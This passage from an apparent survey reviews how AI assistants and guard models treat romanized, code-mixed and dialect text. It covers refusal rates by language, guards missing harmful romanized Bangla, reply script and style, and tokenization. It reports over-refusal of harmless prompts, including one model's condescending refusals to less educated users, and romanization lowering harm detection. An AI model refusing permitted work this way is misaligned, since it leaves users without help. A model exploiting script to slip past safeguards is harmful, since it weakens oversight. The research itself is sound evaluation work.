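Suppose a guard wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages and the assistant wrongly refuses 5% of those that get through. Together they refuse 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9% of harmless messages. Now suppose the guard misses 60% of harmful messages and the assistant, without a guard, would help with 30% of them. If the two fail independently, the assistant helps with 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of harmful messages. If the guard misses every harmful message that the assistant would help with, the figure stays at 30%.

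A model that screens requests and the model that answers them are likely to fail on the same romanized text, because a spelling that one can't read may also be unreadable to the other. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) simulated an extreme case in which each of six models screened its own input. For romanized Bangla (also called Bengali), this screening reduced compliance with harmful requests only from 34.0% to 29.1%.

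Most of the studies below test a model without a separate guard, so a finished product may refuse requests more often than these studies found. Users usually can't tell which component refused their request.

### Why one refusal rate is not enough

A single refusal rate combines correct and mistaken refusals. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured the two separately for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested 23 languages, each with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts machine-translated from English. They called a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. The six low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

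| | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 87.9% | 43.9% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| All prompts refused | about 47% | about 28% |

In low-resource languages, the models more often refused harmless prompts and more often failed to refuse harmful ones. The last row alone could wrongly suggest that they were only less cautious in these languages, and so more helpful to their speakers. One model, Qwen2.5 7B, refused 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with whether a prompt was harmful.

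The 9.8% average refusal rate is probably somewhat too high. GPT-4o-mini labeled which replies were refusals, and in a check of 600 replies in low-resource languages, it counted 146 refusals where people counted 127. Yoruba also raises the average, because Qwen refused 40% of harmless Yoruba prompts and Gemma 2 9B refused 30%. Without Yoruba, the average is 6.5%.

When prompts are in Hindi or Arabic in their usual scripts, the models do worse than in English mostly because they fail to refuse harmful requests. The three models refused only 1.0% to 3.4% of harmless prompts in these languages. But two of them, Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B, refused about two thirds of harmful prompts in Hindi, compared with about nine tenths in English.

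### Stated identity and written dialect

Aziz and colleagues varied the language of the request, while other researchers have kept the language the same and varied what the model is told about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave three models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, each preceded by a short biography of an invented user. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models gave fewer correct answers when the biography described someone with little education or weak English.

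Claude 3 Opus also refused less educated users who were not native English speakers more often, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B did not. Claude declined to answer almost 11% of these users' questions, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. It sometimes replied that a question seemed too technical for someone with the user's background, although it answered the same question correctly for others. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users.

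These models are obsolete. The experiment also can't show how they treated people who write nonstandard English, because the biography stated the user's traits and the questions were in standard English.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how models respond to a user's stated identity and to a user's dialect. They gave two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. Each request came in six versions. Three introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked in sales. Two had no introduction but gave the instruction in African American English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The last had no introduction and gave the instruction in plain English. The models produced over 24,000 usable replies in total.

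Qwen never refused, so the results on refusals come from Gemma alone. Gemma failed to do the task in 1,743 replies, of which 38 were outright refusals and 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt.

| How Gemma received the request | Evasive replies | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| User introduced as Black | 630 | 28% |
| User introduced as White or Singaporean | 848 in total | 19% |
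| Instruction in African American English | 116 | 5% |
| Plain English, no introduction | 95 | 4% |
| Instruction in Singlish | 16 | 1% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect gets around the model's safeguards and brings refusals close to zero. Their counts support a narrower conclusion, because most of the drop comes from removing the introduction. Plain English without an introduction also produced few evasions. African American English produced slightly more evasions than plain English, and only Singlish produced fewer. The study also used a single instruction for each dialect, repeated for every sentence, so a quirk in its wording could explain the difference.

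The evasions may not have been safety decisions. Gemma received an unfinished sentence and asked for the rest of it, which is an understandable mistake. But the sentences were the same, so their being unfinished can't explain why Gemma asked more often when the user was Black. Whatever the cause, a user who has to explain the task again gets worse service.

The two studies are therefore compatible. In each, a description of the user raised refusals in one model but not in the others, and neither study found that writing in a dialect has the same effect. A model can react to the word "Black" or to a stated lack of education without reacting to the grammar and spelling that a reader might associate with either.

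The evidence on dialect is more relevant than the evidence on stated identity for someone who types Hinglish and says nothing about themselves, though both studies tested only English. Stated identity would matter more if the assistant stored facts about its users and added them to later conversations, because a remark about someone's schooling could then affect the answers to unrelated questions months later.

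### Harmless requests in Indian languages

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open models the same 200 harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages, all in native script. The table shows how often the models refused when their instructions described them only as helpful assistants.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
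|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.5% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 15.0% | 11.1% |
| Sarvam-M | 1.5% | 4.0% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |

On average, the models refused 1.6% of the English prompts and 6.9% of the others. The researchers repeated the test with four other sets of instructions. When they combined the results from all five, every model, including Sarvam-M, which its developers adapted for Indian languages, refused significantly more often in each Indian language than in English, a total of 20 comparisons.

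Some of these refusals may be misunderstandings. The AI judge counted any reply without substantive help as a refusal, which could include an answer to a question the model had misread. The prompts were machine translations, and a garbled translation would make such replies more likely.

The Telugu figures are also too high. A native speaker checked 320 of the judge's Telugu labels and disagreed with 68, all of which marked a helpful reply as a refusal. For the other four Indian languages, native speakers agreed with at least 92% of the labels.

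The study mainly examined whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. When the instructions announced a safety test, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages but by only about 1 percentage point in English. An audit that is recognizable as a safety test may therefore overstate how often a model refuses harmless requests from ordinary Hindi or Kannada speakers. Refusals of harmful prompts rose even more, so the same audit would also overstate how well the model catches harm.

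Refusal rates on harmful prompts show that models can refuse more harmless ones for different reasons. Gemma was stricter in Kannada than in English, refusing 93.0% of harmful prompts, up from 71.9%, and 14.5% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. Qwen3 was worse at telling the two apart in Kannada. It refused more harmless prompts than in English but fewer harmful ones (63.8%, down from 80.9%), so making its refusal threshold stricter or looser would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

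### When English gets more refusals

A model can refuse harmless prompts more often in English than in another language. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences about social groups, such as what a group "is known for". GPT-5.2 refused 169 of them in English (3.4%) and none in Swahili. Of the 169, 104 were about race or ethnicity. Gemini refused none in either language.

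The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 reacted to particular English words rather than to what the sentences meant. That would also explain why the result differs from the one for Indian languages. If safety training is mostly in English, a model may learn to refuse requests containing certain English words but not their Swahili equivalents. The same lack of training in other languages could make it worse at interpreting ordinary requests in Kannada. Refusals would then be more common in English on sensitive topics and in Kannada on other topics.

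Some of the English refusals may have been the better response, because an AI judge found a stereotype in 43.4% of the English sentences that GPT-5.2 did complete. The rate in Swahili was about the same, at 44.8%, so more careful answers do not explain the lack of refusals there. The Swahili prompts contained translation errors, including wrong names for some of the groups.

Requests to clean up offensive text show a similar pattern. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models on rewriting hate speech to remove the abuse, a harmless and useful task. Refusal rates in English ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and dataset. Rates were lower in most of the five other languages tested, but those texts were not translations of the English ones and may have been milder.

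Refusal rates can depend more on the model than on the language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often models refused harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. In Bengali, the rate was 5.2% for an Apertus model, 20.8% for a Llama model and 44.3% for an Olmo model. Olmo's rate was even higher in Czech, at 47.9%, so its high refusal rate was not specific to Indian languages.

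### Refusing and failing to understand

A reply that doesn't help may be a refusal, or it may show that the model did not understand the request. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test for African languages, separates the two by sorting replies into answers, refusals and deflections (replies that are off topic or make no sense). The models often refused harmless prompts, in many cases about half the time, but not clearly more often in African languages than in English. Deflections, however, were more common in the African languages. A test that allowed only "answered" and "refused" would misclassify these replies.

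Some apparent refusals occur because the assistant failed to read the message. *IndicJR* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, found many short, formulaic refusals in a sample of replies to harmless tasks. Some wrongly claimed that the user had supplied no text, and others were in English although the prompt was not.

Both kinds of failure leave the user without an answer, but they need different fixes. A developer can reduce true refusals by making safety training less sensitive. That wouldn't help a user whose message the model can't read, and it might let more dangerous messages through.

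The results on harmless prompts so far all concern languages in their usual scripts. It is hard to find a direct comparison of how often assistants refuse the same harmless requests in romanized and native script, although making one would take little work. The nearest evidence comes from Kabir and colleagues, whose test includes 576 customer complaints about products. Six models correctly labeled 99.8% of these as safe in Bangla script and 99.0% in romanized text.

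This is reassuring, but the complaints were an easy case. The researchers made them by inserting negative product reviews into a few templates, and a complaint about a faulty charger contains little that a model could misclassify as a threat. They also tested only how the models labeled the complaints, not how the models answered them. A better test would use harmless questions about medicines, knives or computer security, written in both scripts by people who type that way, and would count refusals and misunderstandings separately.

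### Missed harm in romanized Bangla

The evidence on script is much better for harmful messages. Kabir and colleagues combined prompts from six sources and tested 2,049 of them in Bangla script, romanized Bangla and a code-mixed version. Each prompt has one of four labels. "Safe" prompts contain no harmful request. "Offensive" prompts are insulting but contain no dangerous request. "Harmful" prompts are requests for help with something of low or medium risk, and "severe" prompts involve high risks, such as suicide.

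The researchers had six general models and three guard models label the same prompts. The table shows how many of the 1,351 unsafe prompts each system labeled safe.

| System | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| TigerLLM (built for Bangla) | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
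| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| **Average of the six models** | **47.0%** | **49.1%** | **63.4%** |
| IndicGuard (guard model) | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| PolyGuard (guard model) | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard model) | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |

The general models missed nearly half of the unsafe prompts even in Bangla script, and romanization raised the share to almost two thirds. The increase was small for Gemma 4, so a large increase is not inevitable. Two of the guard models did much better than the general models in Bangla script, but in romanized text they missed about twice as many unsafe prompts and lost that advantage.

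Some of these misses do little damage, because the unsafe prompts include merely offensive ones, such as insults. But the models also labeled 34.1% of severe prompts in Bangla script as safe. They recognized only 12.3% as severe, and about half as many in romanized text.

Unlike the other guards, Llama Guard 3 caught more unsafe prompts in romanized Bangla than in Bangla script. It may be better at recognizing harm in romanized text, or it may flag more romanized messages of every kind, including harmless ones. Its false alarm rate on harmless romanized messages would show which, but the published comparison of guards covers only unsafe prompts.

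The small effect of code-mixing is weak evidence about the messages people actually write. A program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones and left the rest in Bangla script, whereas many people type the whole message in Latin letters. The romanized prompts were also machine-made, and nobody checked them. If some were garbled, part of the increase in missed harm comes from those errors and not from romanization.

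A second study, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), found a similar result in assistants that can use tools, such as a search engine. Four commercial models accepted more harmful requests when the researchers romanized Hindi and Chinese prompts. Their fixed spelling schemes made the text more consistent than most people's typing, so garbled spelling is a less likely explanation.

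#### What the models did with the unsafe prompts

A model that mislabels a prompt may still reply well, so Kabir and colleagues also had the six models answer the unsafe prompts. AI judges rated a reply to an offensive prompt as appropriate if it was useful or safe, and a reply to a harmful or severe prompt as appropriate if it was a refusal, a safe alternative or information that could only reduce harm. The share of appropriate replies was 78.3% in Bangla script, 77.0% in code-mixed text and 68.0% in romanized text.

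This fall of about 10 points combines both kinds of error. Romanization hardly changed the overall rate at which models complied with harmful and severe requests, which went from 35.8% to 34.0%, but the results look different when the six models are split into two groups.

| | Bangla script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4** | | |
| Appropriate replies to offensive prompts | 80.7% | 80.5% |
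| Appropriate replies to severe prompts | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| Compliance with harmful and severe requests | 35.8% | 41.1% |
| **Command A+ and TigerLLM** | | |
| Appropriate replies to offensive prompts | 73.4% | 29.0% |
| Appropriate replies to severe prompts | 78.2% | 71.5% |
| Compliance with harmful and severe requests | 35.9% | 19.9% |

The first four models could still answer romanized offensive prompts properly, so they evidently understood much of the text, but they became more likely to help with dangerous requests. Command A+ and TigerLLM helped with fewer dangerous requests, but they also stopped giving useful answers to offensive prompts. Kabir and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models did not understand the text. If so, the drop in dangerous help is not evidence that their safeguards worked.

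Compliance here seems to include limited help, which is why a model could comply with over a third of the requests while most of its replies counted as appropriate. Between 5% and 22% of replies gave substantial or direct help. The two main judges agreed on whether a reply was appropriate 82% of the time, and a third model decided the rest. No native speakers scored the replies, so the figures for romanized text may be affected by AI judges misreading it, a risk described earlier.

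The same failure to understand can also inflate refusal counts. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* classifies the replies that models gave in Haitian Creole when they did not use a tool. All of these replies from the commercial models were refusals, compared with only 54% from small open models. Another 37% of the small models' replies were generic, garbled or based on a misunderstanding. Counting every unused tool as a successful safeguard would therefore greatly overrate the small models.

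### When the writer is in danger

Missed harm is a failure of service to the victims, even when the person who asked for help with a fraud gets what they wanted. The victims may well belong to the same community as that person, since a threat or scam in romanized Bangla works best on people who read romanized Bangla. If guards miss more of these messages than they miss in English, that community gets weaker protection.

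The failure is more direct when the message is about suicide. Suppose someone types "ab jeene ka mann nahi karta", romanized Hindi for "I don't feel like living anymore". An assistant that recognizes the danger can respond with care, ask whether the person is safe and suggest someone to call, but one that misses it might offer tips for beating boredom. In that case the writer, who asked for nothing forbidden and needed help more than most users do, gets much worse service than an English speaker who received the caring reply.

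Refusing to talk is also a bad answer to this message. A guard that detects the danger and shows a notice about prohibited content labels the message correctly but leaves the person without help. The Bangla test's scoring doesn't capture this. It classes suicide prompts as severe and one source's mental health prompts as harmful, and it accepts refusal as appropriate for both. A model's score on severe prompts could therefore rise if it started turning distressed people away. The test also doesn't report results for suicide messages separately, so it can't show how much romanization affects responses to them.

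A useful test would include messages that show real distress, each written in both scripts, and record whether the replies recognize the danger and offer support, refuse, or miss the danger. It should also include harmless messages that resemble the distressed ones, such as a question from someone worried about a friend or a joke about dying of embarrassment. Native speakers would have to write and score the messages, because people often hint at suicide in idioms, and the study of Roman Urdu found that models have trouble translating idioms in that script.

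Few messages show a risk of suicide, which affects how a service should respond when its guard flags one. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 romanized messages show this risk. A guard that catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 999 false alarms. If the service blocks every flagged message, 999 people lose a harmless answer and 60 people in danger get a refusal. If the assistant instead answers the question and gently asks whether the person is all right, a false alarm takes a few seconds of the user's time. The service can then tolerate more false alarms and use a more sensitive guard, which would find some of the 40 people the first guard missed.

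## The language, script and style of the reply

An assistant can understand a Hinglish question and still give an answer that the user can't read or finds too familiar in tone. It has to choose a language, a script and a level of politeness, and decide how closely to copy the user's writing. Here are four possible replies to the bank customer's question, "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" In each, the assistant tells the customer to fill in a form and bring proof of identity and income.

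| Reply | Text | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| English | You need to fill in the application form and bring proof of your identity and income. | Someone who reads English easily and mixes in Hindi out of habit |
| Hindi in Devanagari | आपको आवेदन पत्र भरना होगा और पहचान और आय का प्रमाण लाना होगा। | Someone who went to school in Hindi and types in Latin letters because it is faster |
| Polite Hinglish | Aapko application form bharna hoga, aur ID aur income proof lana hoga. | Someone who speaks Hindi but can't read Devanagari |
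| Casual Hinglish | Bas form bhar de yaar, aur ID aur income proof le aana. | Someone who wants the assistant to talk like a friend |

The question alone doesn't show which of these people wrote it. It could also be everyday Urdu, so the writer may be a Pakistani who reads the Perso-Arabic script but not Devanagari. It also doesn't show how formal the reply should be. Hindi has a polite word for "you" (*aap*), a familiar one (*tum*) and an intimate one (*tu*), and the customer used none of them. The casual reply uses a verb form that goes with *tu* and calls the customer "yaar" ("buddy"), which many people would find rude from a bank.

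The script that people type is an imperfect guide to what they like to read. In *Do LLMs Model Human Linguistic Variation?*, Choudhary, Jindal and colleagues (2026) showed 32 people Hindi sentences in Devanagari, in casual romanization ("wo naach rahe hain", "they are dancing") and in a formal romanization scheme ("vo naacha rahe hain"). The participants liked Devanagari and the casual spelling about equally, and the formal scheme much less. An assistant that replies in romanized Hindi should therefore spell it as ordinary users do.

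### How often models switch to English

Das and colleagues measured how often models replied in English to code-mixed questions. They call this the register defection rate and count a reply as a defection if more than 70% of its words are English. All the models defaulted to English in pilot tests without an instruction to keep to the user's language and script, so the researchers included that instruction in every prompt.

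| Model | Lightest mixing | Heaviest mixing | Average of three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B (built for Hindi) | 10.4% | 20.7% | 16.5% |
| TamilLLaMA-7B (built for Tamil) | 16.6% | 21.3% | 19.9% |
| Sarvam-30B | 22.4% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.4% | 40.6% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39.2% | 50.3% | 44.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 48.3% | 61.2% | 54.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
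| Qwen3-4B | 99.9% | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

If these figures are right, Claude did not follow the instruction more than a third of the time, and some open models almost never followed it. Most real users don't add such an instruction, so they would get English even more often.

However, the defection rate may count romanized text as English. Das and colleagues also trained two Llama models on romanized mixed examples. These models gave exactly the expected answer about 86% of the time, yet their defection rate was 99.9%. The researchers attribute the high rate to the Latin script of the answers. For these two models, they counted a reply as English if more than 70% of its tokens used only basic Latin characters, as any Hinglish reply does.

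For the main results, the paper describes a better check, in which a program identifies the language of each word. But if the researchers used the character check there too, a low rate would mean that a model had often replied in Devanagari or Tamil script, against its instructions. Models trained mostly on native-script text would then get the lowest rates, as the Indian models did, so the ranking fits either explanation.

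The better check also has problems. At the lightest level of mixing, about three quarters of the replaceable words in the questions were still English, so a reply that copied the mix exactly could count as a defection. In several tasks the answer was a number, such as 1 for a positive review, which isn't in any particular language. But the commercial models' defection rates rose as the questions became less English. If the researchers used the better check, this suggests that some of the switching is real, because models that copied the user would have used less English.

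Worked examples seem to improve accuracy, which the researchers attribute mainly to fewer English replies on classification tasks. A sounder test would have native readers record the language and the script of each reply separately, because users who can read English but not Devanagari, or the reverse, may be happy with a reply in the one they can read.

### Mixing languages as speakers do

A reply in Hinglish can still sound wrong if it mixes the languages where speakers wouldn't. For many actions, Hindi speakers can use a Hindi verb or an English one followed by a form of "karna" ("to do"). "They are dancing" can be "wo naach rahe hain" or "wo dance kar rahe hain". Both are grammatical, but speakers often prefer one.

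Choudhary and colleagues tested whether models share these preferences. Fourteen native speakers rated pairs of sentences for 30 verbs on a seven-point scale. They clearly preferred the Hindi verb for 13 verbs, such as "tear", and the English verb for three, such as "kiss". For 12 verbs, such as "change", they had no clear preference, and for the other two they seemed to split into groups.

The researchers then calculated how surprising seven models found each sentence, a quantity called perplexity. For a sentence of N tokens, it is

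perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If the Hindi version has a lower perplexity than the English one, the model prefers the Hindi verb. The researchers compared the versions in five sentence patterns and three spellings, and took the majority result for each verb.

The models did no better than chance. They put between 20% and 40% of the verbs in the right group (Hindi preferred, English preferred or either acceptable). Answering "either" every time would have been right for 14 of the 30 verbs, or 47%. Llama 3.1 70B preferred Hindi for 23 verbs, while Sarvam-1, despite its Indian training data, preferred English for 20.

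Sarvam-1's perplexities contained some useful information. A simple classifier trained on them and on the human ratings distinguished verbs with a clear Hindi preference from the rest with 80% accuracy. But the researchers chose the best of many combinations of measurements without confirming it on new data, so the true accuracy is probably lower.

All seven were base models, which lack the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, and the study measured probabilities, not replies. The result is therefore weak evidence that assistants write unnatural Hinglish, but better evidence that a developer can't use a model's own probabilities to check whether its Hinglish sounds natural.

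Unnatural mixing can make an assistant less useful and less pleasant. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people completed a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed the mixing when it was predictable, but they enjoyed the task less and completed it less successfully when the mixing was random or ungrammatical, as in "la fork", where the article is feminine but the Spanish word for "fork" is masculine.

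### Silent correction of African American English

Assistants also continue and edit text that users have written, and a change of style then alters the user's own words. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines whether models shift such text towards standard English.

The researchers took 17,479 tweets in African American English and had Gemini 3 Flash translate each into standard American English. They split each version into an opening and a continuation. They then gave six open models an opening in one dialect and had them choose which of the two continuations followed it better. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The table shows how often each model chose the continuation in the other dialect.

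| Model | Chose standard English after African American English | Chose African American English after standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 69.6% | 20.1% |
| Phi-4 | 59.9% | 20.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 56.6% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.5% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.6% | 33.8% |

Four models usually dropped African American English but kept to standard English. DeepSeek-R1 chose almost at random, and Gemma treated the dialects about equally.

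The paper concludes that all six models favor standard English, because each gave the standard continuation a lower perplexity even after an opening in African American English. But unusual spelling also raises perplexity. One of the tweets begins "My Fone Kno Me So Well", and if a model gives the standard version of its ending a lower perplexity, the spelling and capital letters may be as much the reason as the dialect.

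The percentages in the table also depend on where the researchers split the sentences. With a different split, Phi-4 chose the matching African American English continuation 60% of the time instead of 40%. The researchers think this happened because poorly aligned splits left missing or repeated words in the other continuation, which made it easy to reject. The models were also choosing between continuations, so the percentages don't measure how often an assistant would rewrite a user's text if asked to edit it.

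When an assistant rewrites dialect in standard English, it can change the meaning. In African American English, "she be working late" means that she often works late, while "she is working late" describes what she is doing now. A rewritten message to a sister or friend may also sound as if someone else wrote it. The paper cites earlier research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" produced the strongest preference for standard English, so they may be the phrases most likely to be rewritten.

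#### Steering a model towards the user's dialect

The same paper tests activation steering, a remedy that changes a model's internal activity while it generates text and needs no retraining. A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers gave each model 7,000 pairs of openings, one in each dialect, and subtracted the activations for standard English from those for African American English. They averaged the differences at each layer to get a "dialect direction".

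To find the layers that mattered most, they added noise to the model's input at the dialect words, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where this did most to bring back a preference for the matching continuation. While the model was running, they changed the activations in those layers to

h′ = h + β × w × v,

where h is the original activations, v is the dialect direction, w is the layer's share of the effect and β is the overall strength.

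Steering raised the share of matching choices after African American English by 18 to 24 points, to between 50% and 66%, and changed the share after standard English by no more than 3 points. Fine-tuning raised the share after African American English by 6 to 12 points, and giving the model four worked examples raised it by 5 to 10. Scores on general knowledge and math tests hardly changed, but Phi-3 became noticeably worse at predicting standard English text.

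Three speakers of African American English on the research team also compared continuations of 200 posts without knowing which came from a steered model. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and the ordinary one 9.8% of the time. They called 35.2% of the ordinary continuations exaggerated, compared with 5.1% of the steered ones. A continuation in standard English is unlikely to seem exaggerated, so the ordinary models probably often wrote an exaggerated version of the dialect.

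Only someone with access to a model's internals can steer it this way. A developer would also have to decide when to do so, which depends on what users want.

### What users want

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans how a model should write in seven situations, such as completing an email or helping with a personal task. They could choose standard English, African American English, automatic matching of the user's dialect, a setting that lets the user switch between dialects, or no preference. Standard English and the user-controlled setting were the most popular answers in most situations. People favored standard English for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages.

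In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked university students who regularly use African American English to rate 100 written conversations with a chatbot acting in roles such as doctor, teacher or shop assistant. The chatbot wrote either in standard English or in light, medium or heavy African American English. The students rated standard English highest on every measure, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability for the role. The heavy version did worst.

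The result was different for speech, where a chatbot with an African American voice and standard English wording did better than one with a standard American voice and the same wording. Only 12 people rated the written chatbots, and only eight rated the spoken ones. The researchers changed only the chatbot's side of each conversation, so the ratings don't show how people would feel if they wrote in African American English and the assistant matched them.

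Studies of Hinglish users are more favorable to matching the user's language mixing. Bawa, Choudhury and Bali (2018), in *User Perception of Code-Switching Dialog Systems*, identified three groups of users with different attitudes to chatbots that mix languages. They also found that people cared how fluently a chatbot mixed languages and whether it responded to their own mixing.

*Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?* (Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues, 2020), a larger study published two years later, compared a chatbot that used one language with two that could mix. According to a talk abstract published by AUTS, an Indian academic institution, one always mixed, while the other added small hints of mixing and continued only if the user mixed too. Users strongly preferred chatbots that could mix. *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) reports that they also tended to prefer ones that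 copied their own pattern. But a person helped to run these chatbots behind the scenes, so their Hinglish may have been more natural than a model's.

There seems to be no similar study of what Arabizi users want from an assistant. The nearest evidence is from Keleg and colleagues, who asked people which script they use when replying to someone. Algerian and Lebanese participants tended to match the other person's script. Whichever script the other person used, Egyptians leaned towards Arabic script, while Tunisians and Moroccans were more likely than the rest to use Arabizi. An assistant that always matched the user's script would therefore follow the custom in Algeria and Lebanon better than in Egypt.

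### Whether to copy the user

The best argument for copying a user's language and script is that the user can almost certainly read the reply. Someone who typed the loan question can read Hinglish in Latin letters, but answering in English or Devanagari means guessing about their education.

Copying also avoids teaching people that they have to write in English. Research reviewed by Bush and colleagues suggests that multilingual users tend to adapt to what they expect a system to understand, so someone who gets an English answer to a Hinglish question may write the next one in English. Copying won't help people who have already switched, but the hints of mixing that the chatbot offered might, since they showed users that Hinglish was welcome.

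The main argument against imitation is that it can become caricature. In the study by Sandoval and colleagues, 228 Black Americans also rated texts that models had continued in African American English. On average, they didn't find most of the models' writing mocking or offensive. But one continuation by Mixtral included "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?", and a rater strongly agreed that it sounded like someone making fun of Black Americans. Llama 3's continuations of tweets averaged 0.14 for mockery on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.79 for the human originals.

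A model can also copy a tone that the user didn't intend it to copy. According to *A Survey of Code-switching*, a study of 430,000 tweets by Hindi-English bilinguals found that people preferred Hindi for expressing negative feelings, and a later study found the same for swearing. A customer who switches to Hindi may therefore be annoyed. Replying in Hindi is fine, but copying the customer's tone would make things worse.

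These arguments mostly concern different parts of a reply, so an assistant can copy some features of the user's writing and not others. For a Hinglish question, a sensible default is to copy the language and script, use common spellings even if the user's are unusual, and stay polite, as the third reply in the example does. For African American English, the surveys support answering in standard English unless the user asks for something else. But when the assistant edits a user's text, it should keep the dialect and point out any change that goes beyond what the user requested.

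Asking users which language and script they want is better than guessing when a wrong guess would leave them unable to read the answer. Amazon lets people in India tell its voice assistant, "Alexa, speak in English and Hindi", or change the language in the app. A text assistant could offer a similar choice the first time someone writes in romanized Hindi, then remember the answer. Asking every time would give these users an extra step that English users don't have.

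A remembered choice can also be wrong, because several members of a family may share a phone, or one person may want Hinglish for a quick question but Devanagari for something to show a grandparent. The assistant should make the setting easy to change and shouldn't apply it automatically to text meant for someone else. A person who asks in Hinglish for help with a letter to the bank may well want the letter in English.

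## Where the gap arises: tokenizers, training data and reward models

A Hinglish message goes through a tokenizer to a model whose behavior depends on the web text it learned from and the reward model that later scored its replies. A fault in any of these could cause the failures described so far, whether the assistant misreads a message or understands it and makes a bad decision. Developers need to know which one is responsible, because a better tokenizer won't help much if the model has seen hardly any romanized text.

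Researchers have used romanized text to study tokenizers, language filters and models' internal activity. The evidence on quality filters, training updates and reward models comes from studies of English dialects, mainly African American English.

### How a tokenizer cuts romanized words

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and searches a large body of text for the pair of neighboring pieces that occurs most often. It adds the merged pair to the vocabulary and repeats the search until the vocabulary is full. Fertility measures how finely a tokenizer cuts a text:

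fertility = number of tokens / number of words.

Spelling affects this number. *Automatic Normalization of Word Variations in Code-Mixed Social Media Text* gives three romanized spellings of the Hindi word खाया ("ate"): khaya, khaaya and khAya. As an invented example, suppose a tokenizer's vocabulary contains every single letter and the pieces kh, ya, aya, खा and या. Real tokenizers may split the words differently.

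| Written form | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| खाया | खा + या | 2 |
| khaya | kh + aya | 2 |
| khaaya | kh + a + aya | 3 |
| khAya | kh + A + ya | 3 |

The three romanized spellings take eight tokens, so their fertility is 8/3, or about 2.7, compared with 2 for the Devanagari word. The bigger problem is that the romanized word produces three different token sequences, while the Devanagari word always produces the same two tokens. A model trained on many examples of "kh + aya" still has to learn that "kh + A + ya" means the same thing.

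Without the two Devanagari pieces, खाया would take four tokens, one for each character. Older tokenizers often split Devanagari this way. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) found in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* that GPT-4's tokenizer produced about one token per Devanagari character. They also compared nine public tokenizers on the Wikipedia sentences that native speakers had romanized for the 2020 dataset described earlier. The table shows the number of tokens in the romanized version divided by the number in native script, so a figure below 1 means that the romanized text takes fewer tokens.

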